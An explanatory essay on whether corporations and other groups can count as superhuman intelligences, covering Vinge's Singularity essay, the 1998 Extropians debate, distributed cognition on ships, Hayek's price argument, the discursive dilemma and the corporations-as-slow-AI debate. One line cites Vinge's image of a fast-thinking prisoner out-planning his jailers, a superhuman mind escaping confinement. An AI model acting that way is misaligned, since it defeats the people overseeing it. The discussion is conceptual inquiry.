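# Can an organisation become a superhuman intelligence? Automated corporations, collective thought and the single mind

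## The question, its terms and its origins

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group as a whole to solve problems, regardless of what its members can do alone. Companies, laboratories, armies and governments all have some of it. For instance, an aircraft maker can design an airliner that none of its employees could design alone. For decades, writers on technology have wondered whether a group could have enough of this ability to count as a superhuman intelligence in its own right. The idea has become more practical now that software can make some of a company's decisions. An automated corporation is a company in which software does some or all of the deciding as well as the work. It is fully automated when it needs no humans.

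The first question is whether an organisation of people and machines, steered by fast feedback, can be an intelligence greater than any human. The second is how a group's thinking power grows with its size, and whether enough ordinary people, well connected, can match one exceptional mind. The answers could differ. A tax office with ten thousand clerks processes more returns in a month than any genius could in a lifetime, but it might never find a proof that one good mathematician finds over a weekend.

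### Bandwidth, latency, throughput and feedback

Bandwidth is the amount of information a link can carry per second, measured in bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no choice). Latency is how long a single piece of work takes to pass through a system. People call both "speed", which causes confusion. Suppose someone posts a friend a disk holding a terabyte of data (eight trillion bits), and it takes a day to arrive. The parcel has high bandwidth, averaging about 93 million bits a second, but it also has high latency, because the friend has none of the data until the disk arrives. An old telephone modem has far lower latency, because its first words arrive almost at once, but it carries only 56,000 bits a second and would take about four and a half years to send the whole terabyte.

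Throughput is how much work a system completes in a given time, and latency is how long it takes to complete one job. An insurance office with a hundred clerks, each of whom takes ten days to settle a claim, settles ten claims a day. If it hires another hundred, it will settle twenty a day, but every customer will still wait ten days. To shorten the wait, several clerks would have to share one claim, which works only if the claim can be divided and the clerks can share their findings quickly enough. Adding people therefore raises throughput fairly easily, while latency depends on how well the job divides and on the bandwidth between the people doing it.

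Feedback means using the results of an action to adjust the next one. In real-time feedback, the measuring and correcting happen quickly enough to affect the activity while it is still going on. A cook who tastes the soup as it simmers can still change it, while a review read the following week may only improve the next soup. How quick the feedback must be depends on the activity. A monthly sales report is real-time feedback for building a factory but too slow for running a till.

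### What "superhuman" could mean

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence thinks better than any human, not just faster or with more minds. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together far outperform any present cognitive system in many general domains.

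That last definition is stricter than it seems, because present cognitive systems include today's companies, universities and states as well as individual people. An ordinary company therefore can't be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, however far it outperforms its cleverest employee, because it would have to far exceed itself. Being more intelligent than any individual human is a much lower standard, and a good deal of disagreement about "superhuman" organisations comes from people applying different standards.

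Two of Bostrom's forms have older names. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called a mind that only thinks faster than a human "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind. He thought even the weak kind would be formidable. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would have years to plan for every few minutes of theirs. But Vinge doubted that speed could generally replace quality, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of experience, would ever reach a human insight. One can raise the same doubt about numbers by asking whether a thousand dogs could reach one in a year. The comparison doesn't settle the question for people, because they can explain things to one another in ways dogs can't.

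### Networks "and their associated users"

Vinge wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if they created it before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the world stop working.

He saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. Biologists might improve the human brain. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users would count as superhuman. And large computer networks could "wake up" as a single superhuman entity that includes their users.

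Vinge grouped the routes through networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification. He expected them to be easier than building an artificial intelligence from nothing, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. One of his more modest proposals was software for local office networks that would make teams "more effective than their component members". He suggested that designers think of such a team as a "combination organism" with its own rules of order. The software would keep the group on its subject, hold the shared data, and separate what each expert knew from that expert's ego. He intended it for working teams, and warned that in a political meeting the same software would just enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

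His most ambitious candidate was the internet, which he thought might reach the Singularity before anything else on his list. As evidence he cited Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He argued that the computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity without the help its "group mind" gave the people who maintained them. This is decent evidence that strangers can usefully pool know-how, but weak evidence of a mind, since each useful answer presumably came from one person.

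Vinge thought bandwidth would make the difference. He described existing minds as isolated, with "tenuous" links between them, and expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate at rates far above speech or writing. He guessed that a direct connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. At such rates, he thought, pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He had already tried the idea in fiction. In a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in a reply, the programmer Hal Finney describes Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a story in which technology with telepathy-like powers was binding everyone on Earth into a group mind.

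Also in 1993, the biophysicist Gregory Stock published *Metaman*, whose subtitle refers to the merging of humans and machines into a global superorganism. He held that this superorganism already existed, and that people, tied together by trade, machines and communications, were to human society roughly what cells are to an animal's body.

The comparison is older than Vinge and Stock. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man in *Leviathan* in 1651, and lawyers have long treated corporations as persons for some purposes. Vinge and Stock added machines to the comparison, and with them a reason to think that the whole might become much more capable within a lifetime.

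### The debate of September 1998

The two ideas came together on a mailing list in 1998. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people, including Stock, to critique Vinge's concept. Thirteen of them, including Bostrom but not Stock, sent comments. Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians list, where enthusiasts for radical technological change exchanged email.

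Vinge attached to his answers a short essay on evolution that he had written two years earlier for a British science-fiction convention. In it he wanted an alternative to the picture of animals killing one another. He found one in bacteria, which pass genes directly between very different types, so that the losers in a competition often contribute to later solutions. He found another in corporations. Companies compete mostly over knowledge, he argued, and a failed company's knowledge needn't disappear, because its people can take it elsewhere. Companies also come in every size, contain smaller units, and can merge or split. In Vinge's terms, only a low threshold separates one corporate self from another, and a self can grow or shrink.

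He then imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Nodes would combine into a very large mind to work on an extremely complex problem, then split into smaller minds, perhaps no larger than a human one. A node would keep a recognisable identity for as long as its links to the rest stayed slow.

Vinge used the corporation as a model for future minds, but did not claim that the corporations of 1996 were minds. He wrote that the notion of a company as a living creature was still "a whimsy or a legal contrivance". The corporation is also an incomplete model, because thinking itself would merge in Vinge's network. When two companies merge, their accounts and managers combine, but their employees still think separately and talk at the same rate as before.

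Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, didn't think the gap mattered much. On 13 September, Sullivan (1998) argued in *Singularity: been there, done that* that most of what the list was waiting for had already happened. He began with the High Beyond, a region of the galaxy invented by Vinge, where physical conditions allow higher bandwidth. Its inhabitants are much like people elsewhere, but better organisation lets them make things their neighbours can't copy. Sullivan said the same of rich Western countries, including Japan. He attributed their advantage to mass literacy, reliable contracts, trust, secure property and working prices, which let people join in projects too large for anyone to grasp.

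He then compared the market with the Great Link in *Star Trek*, an ocean of shape-shifting beings who share their thoughts. People in a market use language, writing and prices to form large structures when they need them, and take them apart afterwards. Silicon Valley companies dissolve and their parts recombine. The United States assembled an enormous organisation to reach the Moon and disbanded it when it proved too costly to keep. Before that, a war economy formed and then broke up into civilian firms.

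From this Sullivan drew his main claim, that people could already build superintelligences able to make things too big for one human mind to understand. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Sullivan argued that a chief executive's consciousness wasn't superhuman, but that the executive made decisions on the basis of "superhuman levels of prior processing". Language, money, writing and law had made this possible, and in his view the Singularity, at least in terms of superhuman accomplishments, had either already happened or was under way.

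The remaining question was what direct links between brains would add. Sullivan answered, "Everything and not very much." For individuals the change would be revolutionary and might redefine what it means to be human. For groups he expected the same type of process to run more efficiently, with cheaper training, a closer match between thinkers and tasks, and perhaps more honesty, since the parts would have less self-interest. The links would not guarantee good sense. Companies blunder when a chief executive is stupid or gets the wrong data, but single brains also produce slips of the tongue and contradictions, even though their parts are connected about as closely as anything is.

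The argument is good on what organisations produce but weaker on how they think. Nobody understands all of an airliner, so the design is too big for one person's mind. But somebody may well have understood each part, so the company needn't have had any thought too difficult for one person. Whether real companies pass stricter tests is a separate and partly empirical question. Sullivan also assumed that more bandwidth would only make the existing process more efficient. But if some problems require holding a great many facts in one mind at once, links fast enough to merge minds would also change what a group can solve.

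Hanson agreed with Sullivan the next day and proposed measuring how smart a creature is by how much pay it can command for its labour. Pay can be observed, and people can use it to judge an intelligence greater than their own. But pay depends on scarcity as well as ability, and a company mostly buys labour and sells products, so the measure suits workers better than firms.

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge had already allowed that the self-aware part of a superhuman being might be no deeper than a human. That part would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, making decisions at the top of a vast inner society that did most of the work out of sight. Sullivan's chief executive is in much the same position.

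Vinge and Finney took different lessons from the Y2K bug, the fault that made many programs likely to misread the year 2000. Finney thought the most extreme pessimists about it were overlooking Sullivan's point about what organisations can do. Vinge used the bug in a scenario in which machines never reach human intelligence. In that scenario, the bug is the first famous failure in a long series of attempts to coordinate large systems, and analysts in 2050 explain the failures by a rule he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. The rule is that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each tenfold increase in power adds the same amount of effectiveness. Vinge made up the rule for the scenario and said he wasn't asserting it. It usefully illustrates how any system, not just a computer, could keep growing but gain less and less from its growth.

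Vinge ranked the possibilities in a message of 15 September, included in the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He thought the most likely outcome was that superhuman intelligence would arise very abruptly from "fine-grained" distributed systems (many small networked processors). He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity because people would never learn to manage complexity in software. Intelligence amplification and Stock's Metaman tied for third. He gave no probabilities and called such betting foolish.

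Vinge did say that Metaman had come to seem much more plausible to him, and that it would probably be a very gentle change. He added that at AAAI-82, the 1982 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, someone in the audience had remarked that this version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago. Sullivan's argument was therefore at least sixteen years old when he made it.

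### Group minds with computers in the loop

Vinge later paid more attention to the human side of the network. In notes for a talk to librarians, Vinge (2011) discussed writing and money, which had both been on Sullivan's list. He described writing as a way of outsourcing memory, and money as a single number that lets people compare vastly different things.

In 2012 Vinge spoke at Singularity University in California about what he called group minds. According to his host's account, *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, the term covered the technologies that let ordinary people collaborate on problems at a speed and scale not seen before. Vinge classified these groups by size, from two members to seven billion, and by how long they lasted, from seconds to years. He also distinguished groups that grew from the bottom up from those controlled by a leader or a company. Finally, he considered how quickly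 a group could change its goals and how quickly it responded to events. Response times ranged from microseconds to days.

He was especially interested in large groups with deep, real-time computational support. Each member would have software aides to supplement both quick intuition and slow reasoning, and anyone with a personal question would automatically get statistics drawn from the whole world. He argued that this help would make the general public the most powerful intellectual player of 2013 to 2019. He worried about abuse, especially in services run from the top down, and about people handing over their moral responsibility. He also worried that a society could come to depend on the software and then face disaster if it lost it. He asked his audience to imagine what such a group could not do and to work out how it should collaborate with individual experts.

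## When a group counts as a single intelligence

The groups that Vinge called group minds can solve problems in quite different ways, and only some of these groups resemble a single mind. Four arrangements are easy to confuse.

If a hundred people each guess the number of sweets in a jar and somebody averages the guesses, they form a pooled crowd. They needn't talk or even know about one another, because a fixed rule turns their separate answers into one. People in a market influence one another largely through prices, since each reacts to what others will pay or accept. In a system of distributed cognition, people and their instruments each do part of a calculation and pass on the result, so the answer appears only at the end of the chain. A group agent forms judgements and goals of its own and acts on them with reasonable consistency. A city council behaves like one when it votes for a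 bridge in March and sets aside the money in June.

The AI Impacts article *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists groups that do mental work beyond any one member. Ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any of its staff could, and a team of friends may answer more trivia questions than any of them would alone. The therapists never need to meet, though, and their combined output is just the sum of what each does separately.

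People who call a group intelligent usually mean that its intelligence is more than the sum of its members', and they often call it "emergent". An emergent property here is one that the whole has but no member has, and that follows from how the members interact. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, because each driver brakes a moment after the driver in front. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) argued that groups must have mental abilities and failings that nobody could predict from the members' own properties, because so much depends on how the group is organised. Someone who also knew every link between the members might still predict the result. Emergent doesn't mean better, either. Hutchins simulated communities of simple neural networks and found that more communication between them wasn't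 always an improvement.

### How a ship's crew finds its position

Hutchins's main example was the team that navigates a large US Navy ship into harbour. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of the book, describes a team of up to ten people who mark the ship's position on a chart, usually every three minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, look at landmarks through an alidade, a sight with a compass scale. They report each landmark's bearing (its direction in degrees) over an intercom. A recorder writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud. The plotter then draws a line on the chart for each bearing, and the ship is where the lines cross.

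Each step in computing the ship's position is easy. Hutchins, quoted in Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, called the steps "trivial transformations" that add up to the whole computation when done in the right order. The sailor at the alidade may report three digits without thinking of them as a direction. Senior members of the team understand the whole procedure, but according to Keller and Bazerman, no one is aware of everything going on in it at any given moment.

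The team is also more reliable than its members. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. One reason is that the plotter draws three lines, although two are enough to give a position. The three lines normally form a small triangle, which grows if one bearing is wrong. Another reason is that sailors take bearings before they are promoted to plotting, so a person who receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins thought that nobody had planned this advantage.

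This is good evidence of an emergent ability, but it doesn't show the team thinking anything too difficult for one navigator. Seifert and Hutchins point out that one person usually does the whole job on the open sea. Near a port, the calculations must be done too quickly for one person, and the team mainly adds speed.

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a large ship that lost an important piece of navigational equipment to an engineering failure while entering a harbour. The team tried one arrangement after another, rather chaotically, before settling into a stable new division of labour. It looked like the work of a good designer, but nobody had designed it. Each sailor had adjusted to what seemed necessary at his own post. Hutchins concluded that the organisation had discovered the solution before any of the participants had. One incident can't show how often this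 happens, but it does show that a group's solution needn't start as an idea in somebody's head. The solution wasn't beyond the sailors, though, since they could still have understood it once they had it.

Philosophers who accept that the team computes still disagree about whether it thinks. Blomberg reports that Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa place all actual thinking inside people's brains and treat the rest as computation of another kind. Blomberg also discusses the philosopher John Haugeland's bandwidth test for telling components apart. The parts of a single component exchange a lot of information in ways that are hard to spell out, while separate components exchange much less through a well-defined link. Haugeland used the test to argue that nobody can neatly separate a mind from its body and surroundings. Hutchins similarly drew boundaries where interaction suddenly thins out, so he could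 count a sailor and his alidade as one system while the sailor was taking a reading.

By the same test, the whole team is several minds working closely together rather than one. A bearing in whole degrees contains less than nine bits of information, and the sailors exchange only a handful of bearings every three minutes. Far more information must move within each sailor's head than between sailors. This fits Vinge's view that minds would merge only when the links between them became much faster than speech.

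### What a price tells people

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) described a much larger computation that nobody sees as a whole. Arguing against central planning, he wrote that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is standing idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. Different people hold these facts, and no single mind has them all. A planner can't get them from statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision.

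Hayek asked how little each person could know and still act sensibly. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People who use tin start to economise without knowing which of the two has happened. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer, so users of those materials look for substitutes in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He thought it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could have reached the same solution.

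Hayek explains well why a group can use more knowledge than any member could hold. But he offered an example rather than a measurement, and he granted that the adjustments are probably never perfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid. Prices also solve a quite specific problem. They help people decide how much of each thing to use and where, but someone still has to think of the new use for tin. A commenter on AI Impacts' article observes that nobody has worked out how to get an asset market to design a nuclear plant.

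A market like the one for tin also has no goal of its own, though each trader in it wants something. Blomberg cites Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who study how people use computers and argue that it is hard to interpret a system's activity as problem solving unless the system has an overall goal. The navigation team's goal is to know where the ship is.

### A board that disagrees with its directors

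The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have given the best-known argument that some groups are agents in their own right. It starts from a voting problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a company's three directors all agree that it should expand if and only if demand is growing and it can finance the expansion. They vote as follows.

| | Demand is growing | We can finance it | Expand |
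|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for expanding and still rejects the expansion. If the board adopts the majority view on each question, it will tell its bank that demand is growing and that it has the money, then refuse to expand, even though it has agreed that it should expand if both are true.

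The board could instead vote only on the two reasons and let the decision follow from them. The company would then expand, although two of the three directors oppose it. If the board voted only on the decision, the company would stay as it is, but the board couldn't justify this by denying either reason, because a majority accepts both. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* includes a legal case in which the two methods have the opposite effects. An appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced a confession. One judge believes only the first, another believes only the second, and the third believes neither. Voting on the result gives the appellant a retrial, but voting on the reasons does not.

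Changing the size of the majority doesn't remove the problem. If the board required unanimity, it would no longer contradict itself in the example, but it would have no view on either demand or finance. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions connected like those in the table, no procedure can meet all of these requirements: it works whatever consistent views the members hold, always gives the group a consistent and complete set of judgements, counts all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question. A group that wants to stay consistent has to give up at least one other requirement, usually by letting some of its judgements depend on its other judgements instead of on a fresh vote.

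Such a group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose the expansion also needs a permit, and each director doubts a different one of the three conditions. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so a board that decides by its votes on the conditions will expand, although every director thinks it shouldn't. The judgement belongs to the board in a fairly strong sense, because nobody could find it by asking the directors whether to expand.

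The board's judgement may still be bad. If demand is falling, Director C was right about demand and the board is about to waste a lot of money. The dilemma shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members', but gives no reason to expect it to be better. Which way of voting is right more often depends partly on how reliable the directors are on each question.

Critics also doubt that the dilemma reveals a new agent. Directors who understand the procedure can vote strategically. Director B, who wants to stop the expansion, could claim to think that demand is falling so that the board rejects one of the reasons for it. An observer would need to know what Director B wanted to explain that result, and treating the board as a mind would hide this motive. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no break between the attitudes of groups and those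 of their members. It concludes that the dilemma matters for designing institutions but doesn't settle what kinds of things exist in the social world. Even on that reading, a company needs some procedure for keeping its decisions consistent.

### Four groups compared

A trivia team is mostly a pooled crowd whose members can talk. AI Impacts notes that such teams typically compare answers and accept the one the group finds most credible, so the accepted answer is one that a member had already thought of. Sometimes one player remembers the film and another remembers who directed it, and together they work out a name that neither would have found alone, which is distributed cognition on a very small scale. The team has a goal, but it rarely has to keep its answers to different questions consistent, so it is hardly a group agent.

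A ship's crew fits distributed cognition much better. It also acts consistently, but largely because one officer is responsible for the ship's movements. Letting one person make the final decision avoids the discursive dilemma, since a group that adopts one consistent person's judgements will be consistent too. The crew's decisions need no mind beyond the officer's, even though the officer depends on a calculation done by other people.

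A stock market combines what many traders know, and traders who spot two prices that don't fit together can profit by bringing them into line, which creates some pressure towards consistency. But the market has no plan to keep to, and the traders, not the market, act on its prices.

A company can contain all of these arrangements. It might average its sales staff's forecasts, buy its materials in a market, and pass a design between engineers who each understand one part. It becomes a group agent to the extent that its procedures keep these activities consistent with one another and with its goals. If the sales staff promise a machine that the factory has already decided not to build, the company isn't behaving like one person, even though the law may still treat it as one. If a founder makes every decision, the company may behave very consistently, but all of its judgement is the founder's.

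Whether a group is an agent has little to do with how capable it is. A parish council can be a group agent even if it only decides simple matters, such as where to put a bench. The tin market solves a problem too large for any planner, even though it isn't an agent. Psychologists have tried to measure a group's ability across many tasks, which is a separate question from whether the group has judgements of its own. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence also concerns only a system's performance, so a group could meet it without being an agent. To count as a single superhuman intelligence in the fuller sense, a company would need the council's consistency as well as abilities that no person has.

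A group wouldn't need to be conscious to count as a single intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China each following a simple rule, so that together they reproduced the workings of a human mind for an hour. The nation would then be as intelligent as a person, but Block thought it would have no experiences. The lecture notes *Functionalism and qualia* explain that he used the case against functionalism, the theory that having a mental state is a matter of having a state that plays the right role, because he thought the theory would credit the nation with experiences. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argued in favour of group consciousness. He imagined woolly, mammoth-like aliens whose heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and who talk and make friends much as people do. In his view, a materialist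 who accepts that these aliens and rabbits are conscious should accept that a "rather dumb group entity" such as the United States probably is too. Kammerer replied in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel responded in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that Kammerer's principle looked ad hoc and might not even rule out consciousness in existing groups.

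## Whether existing corporations are already superhuman

Sullivan's claim that people had already built superintelligences out of one another has found many advocates since 1998. One essay, Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, has the conclusion for a title. Most versions of the argument run roughly like this:

1. Companies pursue goals.
2. They do mental work that no person could do, such as designing an airliner or a rocket.
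3. Anything that outperforms every human at mental work is a superhuman intelligence.
4. So companies are superhuman intelligences.

Each premise is easy to believe on its own. Most of the disagreement is about how much mental work the third must cover.

### Companies as slow AI

In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers (2012) used a leading textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A company fits this definition easily. It has goals and plans, and it spends money to carry them out. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, though Kuipers thought most of it was in its employees' heads.

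Kuipers's best example was Apple's decision in 1985 to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, which he argued would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He granted that the firing also involved politics among senior managers, but he compared their struggle to the competition between signals in a brain, where one group of neurons wins and the person acts. But he thought nobody could really tell a tiny company apart from the people who created it.

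*Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) argues that if intelligence is the ability to solve problems one hasn't seen before, then companies have it, including many that are too complex for any one manager to control.

The best-known version comes from the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. A company keeps an employee only until software can do the job more efficiently, and it can replace anyone, even its chief executive, with another person, much as a body replaces its cells. Besides its official goal, such as making electric cars, every company has the unstated goal of bringing in revenue, because without it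 the company goes bust or a bigger one buys it. According to Boing Boing (2017), the writer Ted Chiang also sees corporations as slow AIs.

But Stross was mainly explaining the goals companies pursue, and his argument gives little indication of how clever they are. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that companies and future AIs are both "non-human optimizers", but put evolution in the same class. Evolution relentlessly favours reproduction without thinking, so a company's relentless pursuit of money isn't evidence of a superhuman mind.

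Sebastian Benthall made a more direct case for superhuman intelligence in a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counted an organisation's computers, as well as its people, as part of it. Benthall wrote that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations have a lot of "optimization power", the forum's term for the ability to steer events towards a goal. They also try to become smarter by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. He concluded that many organisations already had "supra-human intelligence" and were actively increasing it, which many of the forum's members feared a machine would do.

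### Whose goals a company pursues

An earlier LessWrong post, *The UFAI among us* (short for "unfriendly AI"), makes an ingenious argument that a company's goals are its own. Suppose Joe works for Apple and wants to make money for himself. If he could put his own values into the company, Apple would give its money to him. Instead, Apple tries to make money for itself. Its goal has the same form as Joe's but benefits Apple rather than Joe, so Joe can't have put it there to serve himself.

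One reader of the post objected that making money for Apple is a roundabout way of making money for its shareholders, who are people. Another mentioned the view that high executive pay in American firms shows insiders doing what Joe couldn't. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, similarly says that people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human agents and shareholders. This can be hard, because a board that votes on the reasons for a plan can adopt it even if every director opposes it. But someone who reads the minutes can still see how the directors' votes produced the plan.

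Whether a company pursues its goals consistently matters more for the argument about intelligence. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a website that explained ideas about AI safety, describes how companies often fail to do so. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal trouble. Employees have little reason to arrange the assassination of a rival's chief executive, because much of the benefit would go to people who had taken none of the legal risk. Even a company's official goal is rather loose. Kuipers notes that American courts let directors consider employees, customers and the environment, as long as they can justify it by the shareholders' long-term interests.

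But people also have mixed motives and give up halfway, and we still say they have goals. The first premise seems true of most large companies in this modest sense. It would be false if it meant that a company pursues profit as single-mindedly as a chess program pursues checkmate.

### Google, calculators and composers

The second premise is hard to dispute. Even Arbital accepts it for Boeing's airliners, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, accepts it for SpaceX's rockets. But Miles adds that a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone but isn't a general superintelligence. Calculators qualify if "mental work" in the third premise means any mental work. If it means nearly all mental work, the argument needs many more examples than the airliner.

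Benthall had asked Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of an institute that studied the risks of advanced AI, whether Google was a superhuman intelligence. Muehlhauser defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments and constraints, and said a superhuman intelligence would have to be at least as good as humans at just about every skill they use, including composing music and handling other people. He agreed that some companies were better than the median human at certain things, such as drilling for oil, but he didn't think any company was as good as humans at everything. He pointed out that a company's brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be as big as a warehouse.

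Benthall replied that one should judge an organisation only on skills relevant to its goals, so an oil company's inability to write a symphony doesn't count against it. He also argued that companies own warehouses full of computers, so their thinking isn't confined to human brains, and that many companies are good at AI research or can pay another organisation to do it.

Benthall's reply about computers is good, and it has become more important as companies have handed more of their thinking to software. His reply about goals sets too loose a standard for broad intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had no goal except winning at chess, so it would have met that standard. Muehlhauser's standard may be too strict, since no human being is good at just about everything either. A fairer comparison would give a company and a talented person the same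 varied list of tasks and let the company hire whoever it liked. The company would probably do better on most of the list, since it could hire a composer to write the symphony and a chemist to do the chemistry.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence, Benthall later complained that Bostrom never defined intelligence in a quantifiable way. The dispute about Google has the same problem. Muehlhauser and Benthall agreed about most of what Google could do but disagreed about which of its abilities should count.

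### Breadth and height

Miles argues that specialisation makes a company's intelligence superhumanly broad but not superhumanly high. On a chart with subjects along the bottom and ability up the side, an engine designer's ability forms a narrow peak, and experts in aerodynamics, structures and electronics have peaks elsewhere. A company that employs all four can match each of them in their own subject, so it covers much more of the chart than any one person could. But it is no better in any subject than its best specialist.

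The distinction is less clear for a finished product. The parts of an airliner affect one another, so an aerodynamics expert who can ask a structures expert how thin a wing can safely be may well choose a better wing than either would alone. Breadth can therefore make the whole design better than any one engineer could manage. It helps much less when the hard part of a problem is coming up with a single idea.

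Games are a good test of whether a company can think better than its best member, because each side has to choose one move at a time. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010, when no program could yet beat the best professionals. The company probably wouldn't play much better than its strongest employee and would lose to the world champion. If it hired the champion, it would only play as well as the champion. Adding players might help a little, since Miles found in a simple simulation that choosing the best of many suggestions brings gains that shrink as the group grows. But Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team that anyone on the internet could join.

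Arbital claims that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing aircraft, and that companies are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee". It gives no data, and data would be hard to collect because the smartest employee rarely runs a rival company for comparison. Investors behave as if one person's judgement can matter a great deal. Fortune (2016) reported that the arrival or departure of a single executive could change a company's value by hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The food company Tyson lost $3.4 billion in market value when it announced that its chief executive was leaving, but the article attributes much of the fall to disappointing results published at the same time.

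Companies also gain little in speed from their size. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, compares corporations with Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. It finds that they come closest to the collective form, as long as the work divides into pieces that one person can handle. They fall short on speed because no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and no number of players could play great chess at one second a move. AISafety.info says they also lack quality superintelligence. Ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded.

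The example of the physicists is a thought experiment, so it illustrates the claim without proving it. The point about speed is more secure, because meeting as a group doesn't make people think faster. Stross had conceded this by calling companies slow. The exception is work that a company leaves entirely to software. One commenter on Benthall's post observed that high-frequency trading systems, which buy and sell shares automatically, were already fast enough to be limited by the speed of light. If the software is part of the company, as Benthall thought, the company can react far faster than any human, but only in the narrow ways someone has programmed.

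### Spotting a company's mistakes

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a stricter test of superintelligence, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains. An agent is efficient relative to you in some area if it never makes a real mistake there that you could systematically predict.

Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you shouldn't be able to tell beforehand that its guess will be 10% too high, because it could have used your reasoning to correct the guess. The closest everyday example is the price of a heavily traded share. Share prices often move by 10%, but according to Arbital, anyone who claims to predict such moves reliably a month ahead is mistaken.

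An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its actions serve its own goals at least as well as the best plan you can think of. A good chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to most people. If it makes a move that looks like a blunder, they should assume they have misunderstood the position, because they have no realistic chance of finding a better move.

Hardly anyone treats companies this way. If an analyst says that a supermarket chain could make 10% more profit by closing its worst shops, other people may disagree, but they don't dismiss the idea just because the chain hasn't done it. Arbital adds that a company's share price commonly rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or drops a policy, when many investors had long known that the executive or policy was a mistake. Those investors couldn't profit from correcting the mistake, because a small shareholder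 can sell the shares or refuse to buy them but can't dismiss anybody. A company's mistakes can therefore last for years, even though investors would quickly correct a mistake in its share price.

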